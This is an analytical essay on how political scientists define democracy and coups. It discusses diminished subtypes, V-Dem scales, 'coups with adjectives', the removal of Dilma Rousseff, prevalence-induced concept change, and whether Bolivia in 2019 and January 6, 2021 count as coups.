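A better test for gerrymandering may be whether the scholar applies the new attribute to every country. Collier and Levitsky note that a revised definition shouldn't be relevant only to the countries that prompted it, and may change how we understand others. A scholar who doesn't count Chile as a democracy because of its generals' powers should also examine the powers of generals in countries everyone calls democratic.

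### Changing the noun

O'Donnell later expressed his worry about Brazil differently. In 1993 he accepted that the country had a democratic regime, because its elections and related liberties met the procedural standard. But he denied that it had a democratic *state*, because its courts and bureaucracy didn't protect citizens' rights in regions where neo-feudal relations persisted.

Collier and Levitsky call this shifting the overarching concept, the broader concept of which democracy is a kind. Scholars had already done this to lower the standard. After military rule ended in Brazil in 1985, some thought the country's politics too poorly institutionalised to be called a "regime", so they wrote of a "democratic situation" or a "democratic government". The second term meant that voters had chosen the current leaders, with no assurance that democratic procedures would last.

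Changing the noun after "democratic" to lower the standard guards against stretching, because the scholar makes a smaller claim. O'Donnell's change raised the standard. It didn't guard against stretching, since he wasn't disputing that the regime was democratic, but it added information and let him leave social relations out of the definition of a democratic regime. The drawback of either change is that the requirements for "democratic" now depend on the noun that follows. Someone who reads only that O'Donnell doubted whether Brazil was democratic will probably think he doubted its elections, which he didn't in 1993.

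A more radical change replaces "democracy" with a word for its opposite. Between 1958 and 1974 Colombia had a power-sharing arrangement called the National Front, and scholars described the country as a "restricted", "controlled", "limited", "oligarchical", "elitist" or "elitist-pluralist" democracy. Bruce Bagley rejected all six terms and called it an "inclusionary authoritarian regime". Levitsky and Lucan Way later did the same when they described Peru under Fujimori as "competitive authoritarianism".

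"Illiberal democracy" and "competitive authoritarianism" could describe some of the same countries. A scholar who uses the first term compares the country with full democracies and asks what it lacks, while one who uses the second asks why an authoritarian government allows any competition. The choice also affects reputations, because "democracy" is a term of praise. Collier and Levitsky offer no rule for choosing and ask only that scholars be aware of the implications. They mention gross violations of civil liberties and severe restrictions on electoral competition as cases where it may be better to drop "democracy". They also note that some adjectives cancel the noun, as in "facade democracy". Calling such a country "not a democracy" would often be clearer.

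### Too many adjectives

All of these strategies produce new terms, many of which mean roughly the same thing. "Guarded", "protected" and "tutelary" democracy all describe countries whose elected governments lack effective power to govern, and "electoral", "hard" and "illiberal" democracy all describe countries with incomplete civil liberties. Some scholars may have coined a term merely to avoid repeating another one.

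Others wanted a memorable label, and Collier and Levitsky don't object to that in itself. They note that game theorists gained much from names such as "prisoner's dilemma" and "chicken", and they credit "polyarchy" and "bureaucratic authoritarianism" with drawing attention to patterns scholars had not seen so clearly before. But they worry that research on democratisation could turn into a competition to invent the next famous concept.

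They therefore add parsimony as a third goal and concede that it conflicts with the other two, since a scholar who coins fewer terms will draw fewer distinctions. Their firmest advice is that scholars should state the definition of democracy they start from, because doing so exposes most duplicate terms. For example, a scholar who has to write "a democracy in which the army can overrule the government" will soon find that three names for it already exist.

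### Measuring instead of sorting

The political scientist Michael Coppedge agrees that a diminished subtype is more precise than a step up the ladder, but he would rather drop types altogether. He argues this in a chapter of Collier and Elkins's *Working with Concepts*, published in April 2026, using evidence from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem). That project asks experts to rate nearly every country, year by year, on hundreds of questions.

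Coppedge observes that a yes-or-no attribute is often a scale with a cutoff. A researcher can record whether an election took place, but can also measure what share of the seats went uncontested, how accurately officials counted the votes, and how many of the winners took office. Saying that a country "has" contested elections means that it lies above some point on such scales. Coppedge proposes measuring each attribute on a scale without a cutoff and combining the scales statistically when a study needs a summary.

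Removing the cutoff answers one of Sartori's complaints about degrees, that a researcher can get rid of exceptions by moving the cutoff slightly. It also keeps information that a cutoff discards. Suppose three countries score 0.49, 0.51 and 0.95 for civil liberties and the cutoff is 0.5. The cutoff separates the first two, whose scores are nearly identical, and groups the second with the third, whose score is much higher.

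Coppedge argues that sorting countries into categories would do little damage if the variation within each category were only measurement error, or if countries clustered tightly around the middle of each category. He looked for clusters in eleven V-Dem measures of civil liberties and found somewhat lumpy distributions with no clear gaps between groups. The variation within categories is not just measurement error either. For example, V-Dem's finer scores show that the capacity of Mexico's electoral authority improved gradually between 1974 and 1989, although it stayed in the same category.

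Coppedge then turns to Regimes of the World, a classification that some V-Dem researchers made in 2018 for people in policy. It sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. The researchers also mark ranges near the borders between categories where they consider the classification ambiguous, and Coppedge reports that 17.5 percent of cases fall into these ranges. He concludes that such typologies give only an illusion of understanding.

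That seems too harsh, since more than four in five cases are not ambiguous by the makers' own standard. But the doubtful cases are often the ones people most want to classify, because a country that declines gradually from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy has to pass through the ambiguous range.

The choice between scales and categories can also change research findings. Collier and Adcock noted in 1999 that graded and yes-or-no measures of democracy agree closely with each other, but they also cited work by Zachary Elkins, who found that a graded measure revealed step-by-step effects of democracy on whether countries start wars, which a yes-or-no measure would miss. In studies of political stability, he found that moving a yes-or-no measure's dividing line could reveal a relationship that had been hidden.

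Coppedge acknowledges that scales have a trade-off too. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy draws on 66 indicators, far more attributes than any verbal definition has. Researchers lose little by combining indicators that rise and fall together. One V-Dem index, for example, captures 85 percent of the variation in its nine indicators of free expression and alternative sources of information. They lose more when the indicators don't move together. Coppedge calculates that a single index of democracy built from all the indicators would keep 57 percent of their variation. Averaging scales hides the differences between countries that reach the same total in different ways, whereas climbing Sartori's ladder drops attributes.

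A country with excellent elections and poor civil liberties might get the same middling score as one with poor elections and excellent civil liberties. Coppedge would have researchers look at the separate scales, which works well when there are only a few. With 66 scales, a name such as "illiberal democracy" is a useful summary because it shows which scores are low. Lauth, Schlenkrich and Lemm (2021), in *Different Types of Deficient Democracies*, similarly argue that diminished subtypes suit concepts with several interrelated dimensions and no clear order among them, and can allow for differences of degree. On that view, a scholar can measure the dimensions and then name the pattern of scores.

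Scales are therefore better for following slow change, comparing countries near the border between categories, and testing whether a little more democracy has a little more effect. But researchers still have to define the concept. Coppedge himself, following Gary Goertz, says that a scale needs a definition of its lowest point and of what changes along it. A scale of self-censorship among journalists might record how many journalists censor themselves, how often they do it, or on how many subjects, and researchers can't determine from data alone which of these "self-censorship" ought to mean.

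A category is also unavoidable when someone has to act on the answer. A government that must suspend aid after a coup has to decide whether one happened, so if its lawyers use a scale, they will have to choose a cutoff.

Scales suit democracy partly because researchers can list the cases without defining democracy. Every country can have a score every year, including the least democratic. Coups have no such ready-made list. Researchers can rate events by the number of soldiers involved or the days the new rulers lasted, but they need at least a rough category to decide which events to rate.

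## What happened to "coup" when adjectives multiplied?

Coup attempts have become much rarer since the 1960s, yet people have attached more and more adjectives to the word "coup". Marsteintredet and Malamud collected "soft", "parliamentary", "constitutional", "judicial", "electoral", "market", "civil society" and "slow-motion" coups from politicians, newspapers and scholarly work. They wanted to know why these phrases were spreading as coups became rarer, and whether the phrases still described coups. They began with Brazil, where people disagreed in 2016 about whether Congress was impeaching President Dilma Rousseff or overthrowing her.

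### The removal of Dilma Rousseff

Rousseff's accusers said that her government had delayed Treasury payments to banks to make the public finances look healthier, a practice Brazilians call *pedaladas fiscais*, or "fiscal pedalling". They also accused her of authorising extra spending by decree without asking Congress. A 1950 law allows Congress to remove a president for "crimes of responsibility", and the accusers argued that both acts qualified. On 17 April 2016, 367 members of the lower house voted to let the case proceed, and the Senate removed her in August.

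The deputies said little about the charges when they explained their votes. Martuscelli (2020), in *Polêmicas sobre a Definição do Impeachment de Dilma Rousseff*, cites a count in which "fiscal pedalling" came up eight times, God 43 times and family 117 times. The most common accusation was corruption, which wasn't one of the charges. Martuscelli considers the removal a coup, and notes that many earlier governments had used the same accounting manoeuvres without anyone treating them as grounds for impeachment.

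Rousseff also accused her opponents of "hiding the coup behind apparently democratic processes" (The Irish Times, *Dilma Rousseff's cry of 'coup' is based on flawed logic*). Her supporters chanted "Não vai ter golpe" ("There will be no coup"). The word has unusual force in Brazil, which had only two decades of democratic rule between its first coup in 1930 and the end of its second dictatorship in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Brazilian politicians talk about a coup, they trigger fears* (2016). Even Fernando Haddad, a member of her party and then mayor of São Paulo, called the word "a little harsh" because it reminded people of tanks and torture.

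In *Is the impeachment trial of Brazil's Dilma Rousseff a coup* (Good Authority, 2016), the political scientist Amy Erica Smith answered no, because Congress had followed the constitutional procedure, but she thought it had misused that procedure. Brazilians had rejected a parliamentary system in a 1993 referendum. In such a system, the legislature can dismiss a prime minister simply because it has lost confidence in the government. Smith argued that the deputies had in effect given themselves this power. She compared them to jurors who convict a defendant because they think she is a bad person.

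The Brazilian political scientist Alvaro Bianchi disagrees with Smith about the meaning of "coup". His definition, in Active History's *Coups in Brazil* (2016), requires a section of the state to bring about institutional change by exceptional means, outside the usual rules of politics. Those means needn't be illegal, so a lawful impeachment can be a coup. Rousseff's lawyers instead disagreed with Smith about Brazilian law. They argued that Congress had violated the constitution by relying on false legal arguments, which would make the impeachment a coup even under Smith's definition.

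Marsteintredet and Malamud classify Dilma Rousseff's removal in 2016 as an impeachment. They point out that nobody suspended the constitutional order and that the relevant Brazilian and international authorities did not call it a coup. Yet Marsteintredet and Malamud reject the Honduran Supreme Court's verdict that President Zelaya's removal in 2009 was legal. Treating the two cases differently is defensible, because soldiers removed Zelaya while Brazil's Congress followed a written procedure. But it means that they, too, sometimes rely on their own judgement of what is legal.

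### Counting phrases in books

To find out whether people were using more adjectives with "coup", Marsteintredet and Malamud searched Google's scanned books from 1800 to 2008 using the Ngram Viewer, which shows how common a phrase was each year as a share of all phrases of the same length. They added together the results for six English phrases ("electoral", "judicial", "slow-motion", "soft", "parliamentary" and "constitutional" coup) and did the same for four Spanish ones (*golpe electoral*, *blando*, *constitucional* and *institucional*).

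In English, "coup d'état" became more common until the 1960s and then declined sharply, much like coups themselves, but the phrases with adjectives didn't decline. In Spanish, the phrases with adjectives were extremely rare until the 1960s but have appeared regularly since the 1970s, and *golpe de estado* was more common in 2008 than in any earlier year.

They then compared the yearly figures with Powell and Thyne's list of coups and attempts, and with a list of coups by Adam Przeworski and colleagues going back to the nineteenth century. A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall together, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

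| Phrases in books | Coups and attempts since 1949 (Powell and Thyne) | Coups since 1949 (Przeworski and colleagues) | Coups since 1804 (Przeworski and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coup d'état" | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| English coups with adjectives | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.37 |
| *Golpe de estado* | −0.19 | −0.12 | 0.35 |
| Spanish coups with adjectives | −0.41 | −0.39 | 0.13 |

Over the whole period, people wrote more about coups of every sort when there were more coups. Since 1949, only the use of "coup d'état" has risen and fallen with the number of coups. The English phrases with adjectives show no relationship with the number of coups, and the Spanish ones became more common as coups became rarer.

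The Spanish result is weaker evidence than it looks. Two series with opposite long-term trends will correlate negatively whatever the reason for the trends, and the frequency of "personal computer" would probably correlate negatively with the number of coup attempts too. The choice of phrases may also have exaggerated the rise. Marsteintredet and Malamud picked adjectives that they had noticed in recent debates, so they would have missed any that were popular in the 1950s and later died out. They also left out "military coup", which would have been a useful comparison. If it had spread as fast as "soft coup", they would have needed to explain why adjectives in general became more common with "coup".

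The larger problem is that the data stop in 2008, before the falls of Zelaya in 2009, Fernando Lugo in Paraguay in 2012 and Rousseff in 2016. Marsteintredet and Malamud believe the phrases have spread further since then, but say they can't confirm it. *Golpe parlamentario*, the Spanish form of the phrase many people used for Rousseff's removal, did not appear in the results, and they didn't search books in Portuguese.

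They also searched two indexes of academic articles, and found 258 on "coup d'état" in the Social Science Citation Index and 187 on *golpe de estado* in SciELO, which covers mainly Latin American journals. The numbers had grown since the early 2000s. In the English-language index, the topic's share of political science articles had also grown since then, though it had peaked in the 1990s. They searched only for the unqualified terms, so the results show that scholars have become more interested in coups, but not whether adjectives became more common.

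### Which adjectives take something away?

Marsteintredet and Malamud start from Powell and Thyne's three criteria for a coup: the perpetrators belong to the state, the target is the chief executive, and the removal is illegal. A "military coup" meets all three and is also carried out by soldiers, so it is a classical subtype. A "promissory coup", whose leaders promise to restore democracy, and a "democratic coup", which replaces an autocracy with a democracy, are also classical subtypes.

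They argue that most of the newer phrases are diminished subtypes, each missing at least one criterion for a coup. They divide these into three types. In the first, the perpetrators come from outside the state. In a "civil society coup", for example, business groups, unions, churches or the media remove a government by undemocratic and unconstitutional means. In the second, the target is something other than the chief executive. In a "slow-motion coup", a country's own rulers gradually move it from democracy to authoritarianism. In the third, the removal is legal, as with a "parliamentary coup". The table shows how they code the main examples.

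| Phrase | Example | State perpetrators? | Chief executive as target? | Illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil society coup | Argentina, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Market coup | Argentina, 1989 | No | Yes | No |
| Slow-motion coup | Venezuela | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judicial coup | Venezuela, 2017 | Yes | No | Allegedly |
| Parliamentary coup | Brazil, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No |

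The "market coup" meets only one criterion. In 1989 traders in Argentina bought hundreds of millions of subsidised dollars, which emptied the country's reserves and set off an economic crisis that led President Raúl Alfonsín to resign early. The traders weren't part of the state and had done nothing illegal. An "electoral coup", meaning the use of elections to keep or change power illegally, meets one or two criteria. A "constitutional coup" meets one when it refers to removing a president. Marsteintredet and Malamud say it meets none when it refers to a president extending his own time in office, as it often does in Africa. That seems too strict, since the president is part of the state.

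"Coups with Adjectives" concludes that "coup" has changed from a classical concept into a family resemblance concept, with no criterion that every case must meet. But it doesn't specify how many criteria are enough. Its diagram shows the classic coup and the three combinations that miss one criterion, which suggests that a case must meet two of the three. The market coup would fail that test. If one criterion were enough, a president who lost a fair election would be the victim of a coup, because the voters removed the chief executive.

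Some of the codings depend on disputed questions. Marsteintredet and Malamud place "soft coup" in the third type because it suggests that the military stayed out or that nobody used force. Under the definition they adopt, though, a coup must be illegal but needn't involve soldiers or violence. A bloodless coup is therefore a full coup, and "soft" only adds a detail. They themselves call one of their examples, Zimbabwe in 2017, a coup.

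"Parliamentary coup" is even harder to classify. Marsteintredet and Malamud accept that a parliament commits a full coup if it removes the president illegally, for example without enough votes. Rousseff's lawyers claimed that Congress had acted illegally. For someone who agrees with the lawyers, "parliamentary coup" is a classical subtype like "military coup", and the adjective only identifies the perpetrators. For someone who follows Bianchi, it is a classical subtype of a broader concept. It is a diminished subtype only for someone who uses the standard definition and admits that the removal was legal, and few people who called Rousseff's removal a coup seem to have admitted that.

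### Where does the self-coup belong?

The word *autogolpe* appeared in a 1971 book on Guatemala by Thomas and Marjorie Melville, and became widely known after Fujimori's self-coup in Peru in 1992. Drawing on such cases, the political scientist Maxwell Cameron defined it as a president closing the legislature and the courts, suspending the constitution and ruling by decree until a referendum and new legislative elections approve wider executive powers. The *Oxford English Dictionary* now includes the Spanish word. Marsteintredet and Malamud think "self-coup" is a poor name because it suggests that presidents harm themselves, and prefer Milan Svolik's "incumbent takeover". But in July 2019 they found over 1,700 Google Scholar results for "self-coup" and over 5,500 for *autogolpe*, so they accept that the term will stay.

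The self-coup is hard to fit into their scheme because its target is the congress or the courts, not the chief executive. They resolve this by arguing that scholars have moved up the ladder of generality, so that "coup" means an attack on the regime, which includes all the main institutions that share power, and a self-coup is one kind of attack on it. This avoids stretching the concept, they say, though it risks confusing coups with other things.

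The solution works only if an attack on any one of the main institutions is enough to qualify. The broader concept then covers both the general who deposes a president and the president who shuts down congress. If the attack must change the regime as a whole, the concept excludes some ordinary coups, such as those in which one general replaces another and rules in the same way. Scholars would then have swapped one requirement for another instead of moving up the ladder.

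Even the workable version, in which a coup can target any of the main institutions, creates a problem for the rest of the scheme. In March 2017 Venezuela's Supreme Court issued two rulings that stripped the legislature of its powers. Under this version the rulings were a full coup, provided they were illegal. Yet Marsteintredet and Malamud classify this "judicial coup" as a diminished subtype. They can't broaden the definition for Fujimori and keep it narrow for the Venezuelan judges unless they show a difference between the cases other than the familiarity of the word "self-coup".

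Marsteintredet and Malamud also put the self-coup in a second place. Their diagram of the three diminished types gives it as the established name for illegal acts by state agents against targets other than the chief executive, just as "revolution" and "impeachment" are the established names for the other two types. Here the self-coup seems to be a separate concept related to the coup. Their Spanish summary, *Golpes con adjetivos* (2020), drops the step up the ladder and keeps only this second position. But they also mention *autogolpe* alongside "military coup" as a long-established phrase, and then write that earlier coups with adjectives met all the conventional criteria, which the self-coup does not.

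The 2019 article is also inconsistent in listing the "neo-liberal coup" as a classical subtype, with the government as its target. The phrase comes from Philip Mauceri's 1995 article on Peru's "neoliberal autogolpe", in which Fujimori attacked other institutions. The government is therefore the wrong target by the 2019 article's own criteria.

The confusion goes away if the classification of the self-coup depends on how "coup" is defined. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the self-coup lacks the required target, so it is either a diminished subtype or a separate phenomenon. If a coup can target any main institution, the self-coup is a classical subtype. Marsteintredet and Malamud could choose either definition, but they would have to apply the same one to the judicial coup.

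### Why would a rarer thing get a wider name?

Marsteintredet and Malamud offer two explanations specific to Latin America. First, more presidents have left office early, through impeachment or resignation after mass protests, while their countries remained democracies. Second, the presidents who fell in the 1990s were mostly neoliberals, but more recently left-wing presidents such as Zelaya, Lugo and Rousseff have fallen. Their falls revived bad memories in a region where the United States had often interfered and the victims of coups had often been on the left.

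Their main explanation is prevalence-induced concept change, a term from psychology for the tendency to widen a category when its instances become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50 percent to 6 percent after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start, while the first group's judgments hadn't changed.

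The effect persisted when the researchers told students in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and when they made the change suddenly instead of gradually. It also persisted when they asked students to judge consistently and offered $10 to the five who did so best. When blue dots became more common, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with more complicated judgements. In one experiment, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, the students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In another, participants acted as members of an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

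Marsteintredet and Malamud suggest that something similar happened to coups. When military coups are rare, a hostile impeachment may look more like a coup than it would have in 1965.

### Does the theory fit?

Marsteintredet and Malamud concede that their findings don't strictly fit the theory, which predicts that people will apply the same word more widely. They found instead that people increasingly used the word *with an adjective*, which they find more puzzling because an adjective should narrow a concept. They argue that the three criteria have stayed the same but the rule for combining them has loosened, so a case can qualify without meeting all three.

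This reasoning confuses how many events a phrase covers with how often people write it. "Military coup" covers fewer events than "coup", but historians could still use it more every year. A count of phrases in books therefore can't show whether a category has widened. Levari and colleagues could show that a category had widened because the same person judged the same colours at the beginning and end of the experiment.

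Another problem with the argument is that, for Collier and Levitsky, a diminished subtype marks a case as only a partial member of the category and leaves the root concept unchanged. Someone who calls an impeachment a "parliamentary coup" in this sense means that it resembles a coup but falls short of one, so the threshold for a coup stays the same. The threshold shifts if readers forget the adjective or speakers drop it, as Rousseff's supporters did when they chanted that there would be no coup. Their chant is better evidence of a widening category than the adjectives are, but they had an obvious political reason for choosing the word.

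The increase in early removals may also explain more than Marsteintredet and Malamud acknowledge. If there are more impeachments, people will have more cases to call "parliamentary coups" even if nobody's idea of a coup has changed. Comparing how newspapers and scholars described similar removals at different times could help separate the explanations. Brazil's Congress also impeached President Fernando Collor de Mello in 1992. Coups were already rare in Latin America by then, so if far fewer people called his removal a coup, rarity alone would not explain the difference, though the politics of the two presidents might.

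Later experiments give another reason for caution. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online. Each participant did it both with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. Without feedback, participants widened the category as before. With feedback, they narrowed it, calling fewer dots blue. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, participants again narrowed the category with feedback, but they widened it without feedback only if they did that version first.

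Nobody tells political scientists whether they have classified each coup correctly, but those who publish lists of coups work from a written definition and have colleagues who object to their mistakes. The effect should therefore be weaker among them than among people arguing on social media. Powell and Thyne, who have kept their three criteria, are probably the least likely to show it.

Psychologists also disagree about how general the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that cultural expectations matter as well as frequency. They add that it is unclear whether the change lasts or only reflects what people have just seen. The change happened within a few hundred judgements in the experiments, whereas coups declined over decades, and many of the people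 now using the new phrases are too young to remember when coups were common.

The theory may still be right about some observers, but Marsteintredet and Malamud have not tested it. They found one trend that resembles what the theory predicts, but it has at least two other plausible causes.

### The three harms

Marsteintredet and Malamud argue that the new phrases hide progress, confuse explanations and have damaging political consequences. Counting every kind of coup together would hide progress. Suppose a region had ten coups in the 1960s, then one coup and nine "parliamentary coups" in the 2010s. The total would stay at ten, even though coups without an adjective had fallen from ten to one.

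It is unclear whether many people make this mistake. During the Brazilian dispute, Defense One (2016) reported Powell and Thyne's finding that there had been at most three successful coups a year in this century, compared with as many as 12 a year in the 1960s. Researchers who use lists of coups like Powell and Thyne's can see this decline whatever politicians call an impeachment. People who know about coups only from the news are more likely to make the mistake.

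The second harm is that a shared name encourages people to expect shared causes. A president who fears a military coup may divide the army into rival forces so that none can act alone, but this would not help against a hostile two-thirds majority in Congress. Marsteintredet and Malamud also stress that coups differ from democratic backsliding, which the government itself carries out. Svolik found that established democracies have become almost immune to coups but not to incumbent takeovers, a difference that a researcher would miss by putting both in one category.

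That is a good reason not to pool the cases under the word "coup", though Marsteintredet and Malamud don't identify a study that went wrong by doing so. Researchers may still want to compare the cases, for example to find out why presidents fail to finish their terms. Marsteintredet and Malamud's general term for removals, "mandate interruption", seems to suit that purpose because it covers coups, impeachments and forced resignations without implying that they are alike in any other way.

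The third harm they identify is political. Calling an event a coup can trigger a suspension of aid, so a careless label could punish a country for a legal change of president. They also describe the opposite abuse, in which the armed forces in Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay called their Cold War coups "revolutions" to make them look legitimate. To guard against both, they recommend a classical definition, in which every criterion is necessary.

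A clear definition would help foreign governments and scholars, but it wouldn't have ended the argument in Brazil, where the two sides disagreed about whether the impeachment met the criterion of illegality. According to an essay in La Vie des idées (2017), anyone who said "impeachment" or "golpe" immediately joined one of the country's two camps. Using the word "coup" also had consequences. Martuscelli reports that deputies from five parties asked the Supreme Court to make Rousseff explain her claim that a coup was under way, and a justice gave her ten days to reply if she wished. A judge banned a debate on the impeachment at a law school in Minas Gerais, though a higher court overturned the ban. In 2018 the education minister threatened to have the authorities investigate a politics course at the University of Brasília called "The Coup of 2016 and the Future of Democracy in Brazil". The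 threat came to nothing, and academics at other universities responded by offering their own courses on the coup.

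## Should "coup" stay narrow when the threats to democracy change?

Marsteintredet and Malamud's advice to keep "coup" narrow is harder to follow now that coups are no longer the usual way for a democracy to decline. Elected leaders who weaken institutions now do more of the damage, and people who want to raise the alarm call this a coup because it is the strongest word they know. Scholars disagree about whether to do the same. Two events are good tests because each had some features of a coup and arguably lacked others. In November 2019 President Evo Morales of Bolivia resigned after army commanders publicly suggested he do so, and on January 6, 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol.

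### The case for hard boundaries

In a chapter of Collier and Elkins's 2026 collection, the political scientist Kurt Weyland argues that academics have widened words such as "coup" and "fascism" because they fear for democracy. Many now also write for the public, and shocking words get more attention than sober analysis. Weyland calls this widening "concept creep", a phrase the psychologist Nick Haslam used in 2016 to describe the gradual broadening of terms for harm, such as "trauma" and "bullying".

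Marsteintredet and Malamud suspect that observers have loosened their standard for what counts as a coup without noticing, because real coups have become rare. Weyland thinks observers have a motive for loosening it. If he is right, a clearer definition won't change much, since people who choose a word for its force already know it is strong. He therefore argues that alarming words are also ineffective as warnings.

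Populists win followers by complaining that the establishment shuts them out, so opponents who call a populist a fascist seem to prove the complaint. Citizens can't stay mobilised for ever, and if defenders of democracy keep announcing emergencies, fewer people will turn out for each one. People may also lose heart. Foreign governments have worked to stop military coups, and if a hurried impeachment also counts as a coup, that effort seems to have achieved little. These are reasonable guesses, but Weyland supports them mainly with general research on how protest rises and falls, and cites no study of how people react to hearing the word "coup" too often.

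Weyland also argues from the record of Latin American presidents, who have lost office early in two distinct ways. Until the end of the Cold War, soldiers usually removed them, openly breaking the law. Since then, civilians have removed them, mostly through legislatures. The army stayed out even in disputed cases such as Rousseff's removal and the 2012 "express impeachment" of Paraguay's Fernando Lugo. Weyland finds only one intermediate case, Honduras in 2009, where soldiers detained President Zelaya with the approval of Congress and, allegedly, on a court's orders. If nearly every removal clearly belongs to one type or the other, a term for intermediate cases has few events to describe.

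Weyland explains the gap by treating each kind of removal as a "bounded whole", Sartori's term for a system of interdependent parts that is either present or absent. Opponents who can use soldiers against a president concentrate on winning over the officers. Chile's Congress passed a declaration against President Salvador Allende in August 1973, but Weyland thinks it only signalled support for the army, which overthrew Allende the next month. Opponents who can't use soldiers, perhaps because other countries would punish a coup, need votes, so the politicians who can supply a majority become decisive.

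Weyland therefore argues that a checklist of elements cannot identify a coup, because the same element can play a different part in a different whole. His example is the conservative dictators of the 1920s and 1930s, who copied youth movements, official parties and leisure clubs from Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany. These organisations inspired little popular enthusiasm, and their members took part only as a formality. Someone using a checklist would have wrongly concluded that the regimes were becoming partly fascist. Only one regime, in Romania in 1940, tried to combine fascists and conservative authoritarians on fairly equal terms, and it soon broke down in fighting between them.

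Weyland takes the arguments about clusters and bounded wholes from Collier and Adcock's *Democracy and Dichotomies* (1999), which uses them more cautiously. Collier and Adcock denied that every concept has a single best meaning, and thought the choice between a sharp line and a scale should depend partly on the purpose of the research. They also warned that a sharp line can break down as the world changes. "Alive" and "dead" seemed to cover every case until advances in medicine led people to add "brain dead".

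Weyland therefore has to show that the gap between coups and other removals exists everywhere he wants scholars to apply it. He makes a good case for Latin America. The gap is less clear in Egypt in 2011, where the army forced President Hosni Mubarak to resign during mass protests. Even a clear gap between ways of removing presidents would not determine how to classify presidents who try to stay in power.

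### Bolivia, 2019

Morales had run for another term, which Weyland calls unconstitutional, and many people distrusted the vote count. Weeks of mass protests followed. The police eventually refused to suppress them, and the workers' confederation, long an ally of Morales, recommended that he resign. The military commanders "suggested" the same only after that. Morales resigned and went to Mexico.

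Some scholars, including Steven Levitsky and a co-author, called this a coup and pointed to the commanders' statement. Weyland replies that the statement had no significant effect because the government was already collapsing. He cites three specialists on the region who also reject the label.

But the test can't be whether the statement had an effect, because most scholars of coups, including Marsteintredet and Malamud, count failed attempts, which didn't bring down the government. Under Weyland's test, an army that seized the palace from a president who was about to fall anyway would not have carried out a coup.

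The order of events matters for a different reason, because it helps to show whether the commanders were giving advice or making a threat. They belonged to the state and were addressing the chief executive, so under Powell and Thyne's three criteria, whether this was a coup depends on whether they illegally tried to unseat him. If they were only repeating what the police and the unions had already made plain, and did not mean to act should Morales refuse, their case resembles that of the Thai general in 2008, whose advice to resign was legal.

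Researchers could learn more about this from the officers' orders and messages, and from what Morales's advisers expected to happen. The argument about Bolivia is thus mostly factual, but the facts concern intentions, which officers have good reason to conceal.

### January 6, 2021

Donald Trump had spent weeks claiming that the 2020 presidential election was rigged. On the day Congress met to certify Joe Biden's victory, Vice-President Mike Pence refused to reject the results, and Trump urged his supporters to march on the Capitol. They broke in, and members of Congress went into hiding until the authorities cleared the building.

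The Cline Center, whose database of coups includes attacks on any branch of government, took almost two years to settle on a classification. It uses five criteria:

- someone initiated the event
- the target has real control over national policy
- there is a credible threat to the target's hold on power
- the perpetrators use illegal or irregular means to seize, remove or disable the target
- the effort is organised

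The attack clearly met the first three. But two days later, researchers didn't know whether anyone had planned it, or whether the attackers wanted to decide who would be president or just to cause disruption.

On 27 January the Cline Center (2021) classified the attack as an attempted "dissident coup", meaning one started by a small group of discontented people, who can include civilians with no position in the government. PolitiFact reported that the Center would also call it an attempted "auto-coup" (the Center's word for a self-coup) if investigators found clear evidence that the executive branch was involved. The Center added that label in *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), after witnesses had testified under oath to a committee of the House of Representatives.

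Other scholars looked at the same day and reached different verdicts. Three of them wrote in the 2022 forum by Powell and colleagues.

| Who | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou | Not a coup, though "self-coup" may fit | A coup targets the incumbent, and the attackers wanted to keep him in office |
| Drew Holland Kinney | Attempted coup by civilians | The attackers wanted to hold on to executive power for Trump |
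| Cline Center | Attempted dissident coup and attempted auto-coup | Organised groups, and Trump himself, tried to take away Congress's power to certify the election |
| Kurt Weyland | Neither a coup nor a self-coup | Trump didn't direct the crowd, which had no plan and no help from soldiers or police |

Weyland's and the Cline Center's accounts of the planning can both be true because they describe different things. Weyland describes the crowd as a whole, which was badly coordinated. The Cline Center describes one or more groups within it that had equipped and organised themselves for violence. Kinney names two of them, the Proud Boys and the Oath Keepers. Whether a few organised groups in a disorganised crowd make the whole event an organised attempt is a question about the definition.

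They also disagree about Trump's role. Weyland says he incited the assault without guiding it, while the Cline Center cites credible evidence that he was actively involved in trying to displace Congress's authority. New evidence could change minds about that, as it did at the Cline Center. But people who agreed on everything Trump did that day might still disagree about whether inciting a crowd is enough for a self-coup.

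Evidence can't settle whether a coup must involve soldiers or police, because the answer depends on what the definition is for. Weyland doesn't count the attack on the Capitol as a coup, partly because soldiers and police didn't take part. The Cline Center doesn't require their involvement, and neither does Kinney, who cites an attempted coup in Syria in July 1963 carried out mostly by civilians. A researcher studying when armies overthrow governments would learn little from the attack on the Capitol, but one studying organised attempts to disable a legislature would be wrong to leave it out.

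Kinney distinguishes a coup from an insurrection by its aim, which is executive authority, but Trump already had that authority until 20 January. Counting attempts to keep power as coups removes the distinction between a coup and a self-coup, which other scholars find useful.

A wide definition also brings in some odd cases. When the Cline Center first added the Capitol attack to its database, the television station KTVZ reported that the only other American event there was a 1948 conspiracy by Communist Party members. The center's director, Scott Althaus, said researchers were considering adding the 1996 killing of an Arkansas family by white supremacists who wanted to found their own nation.

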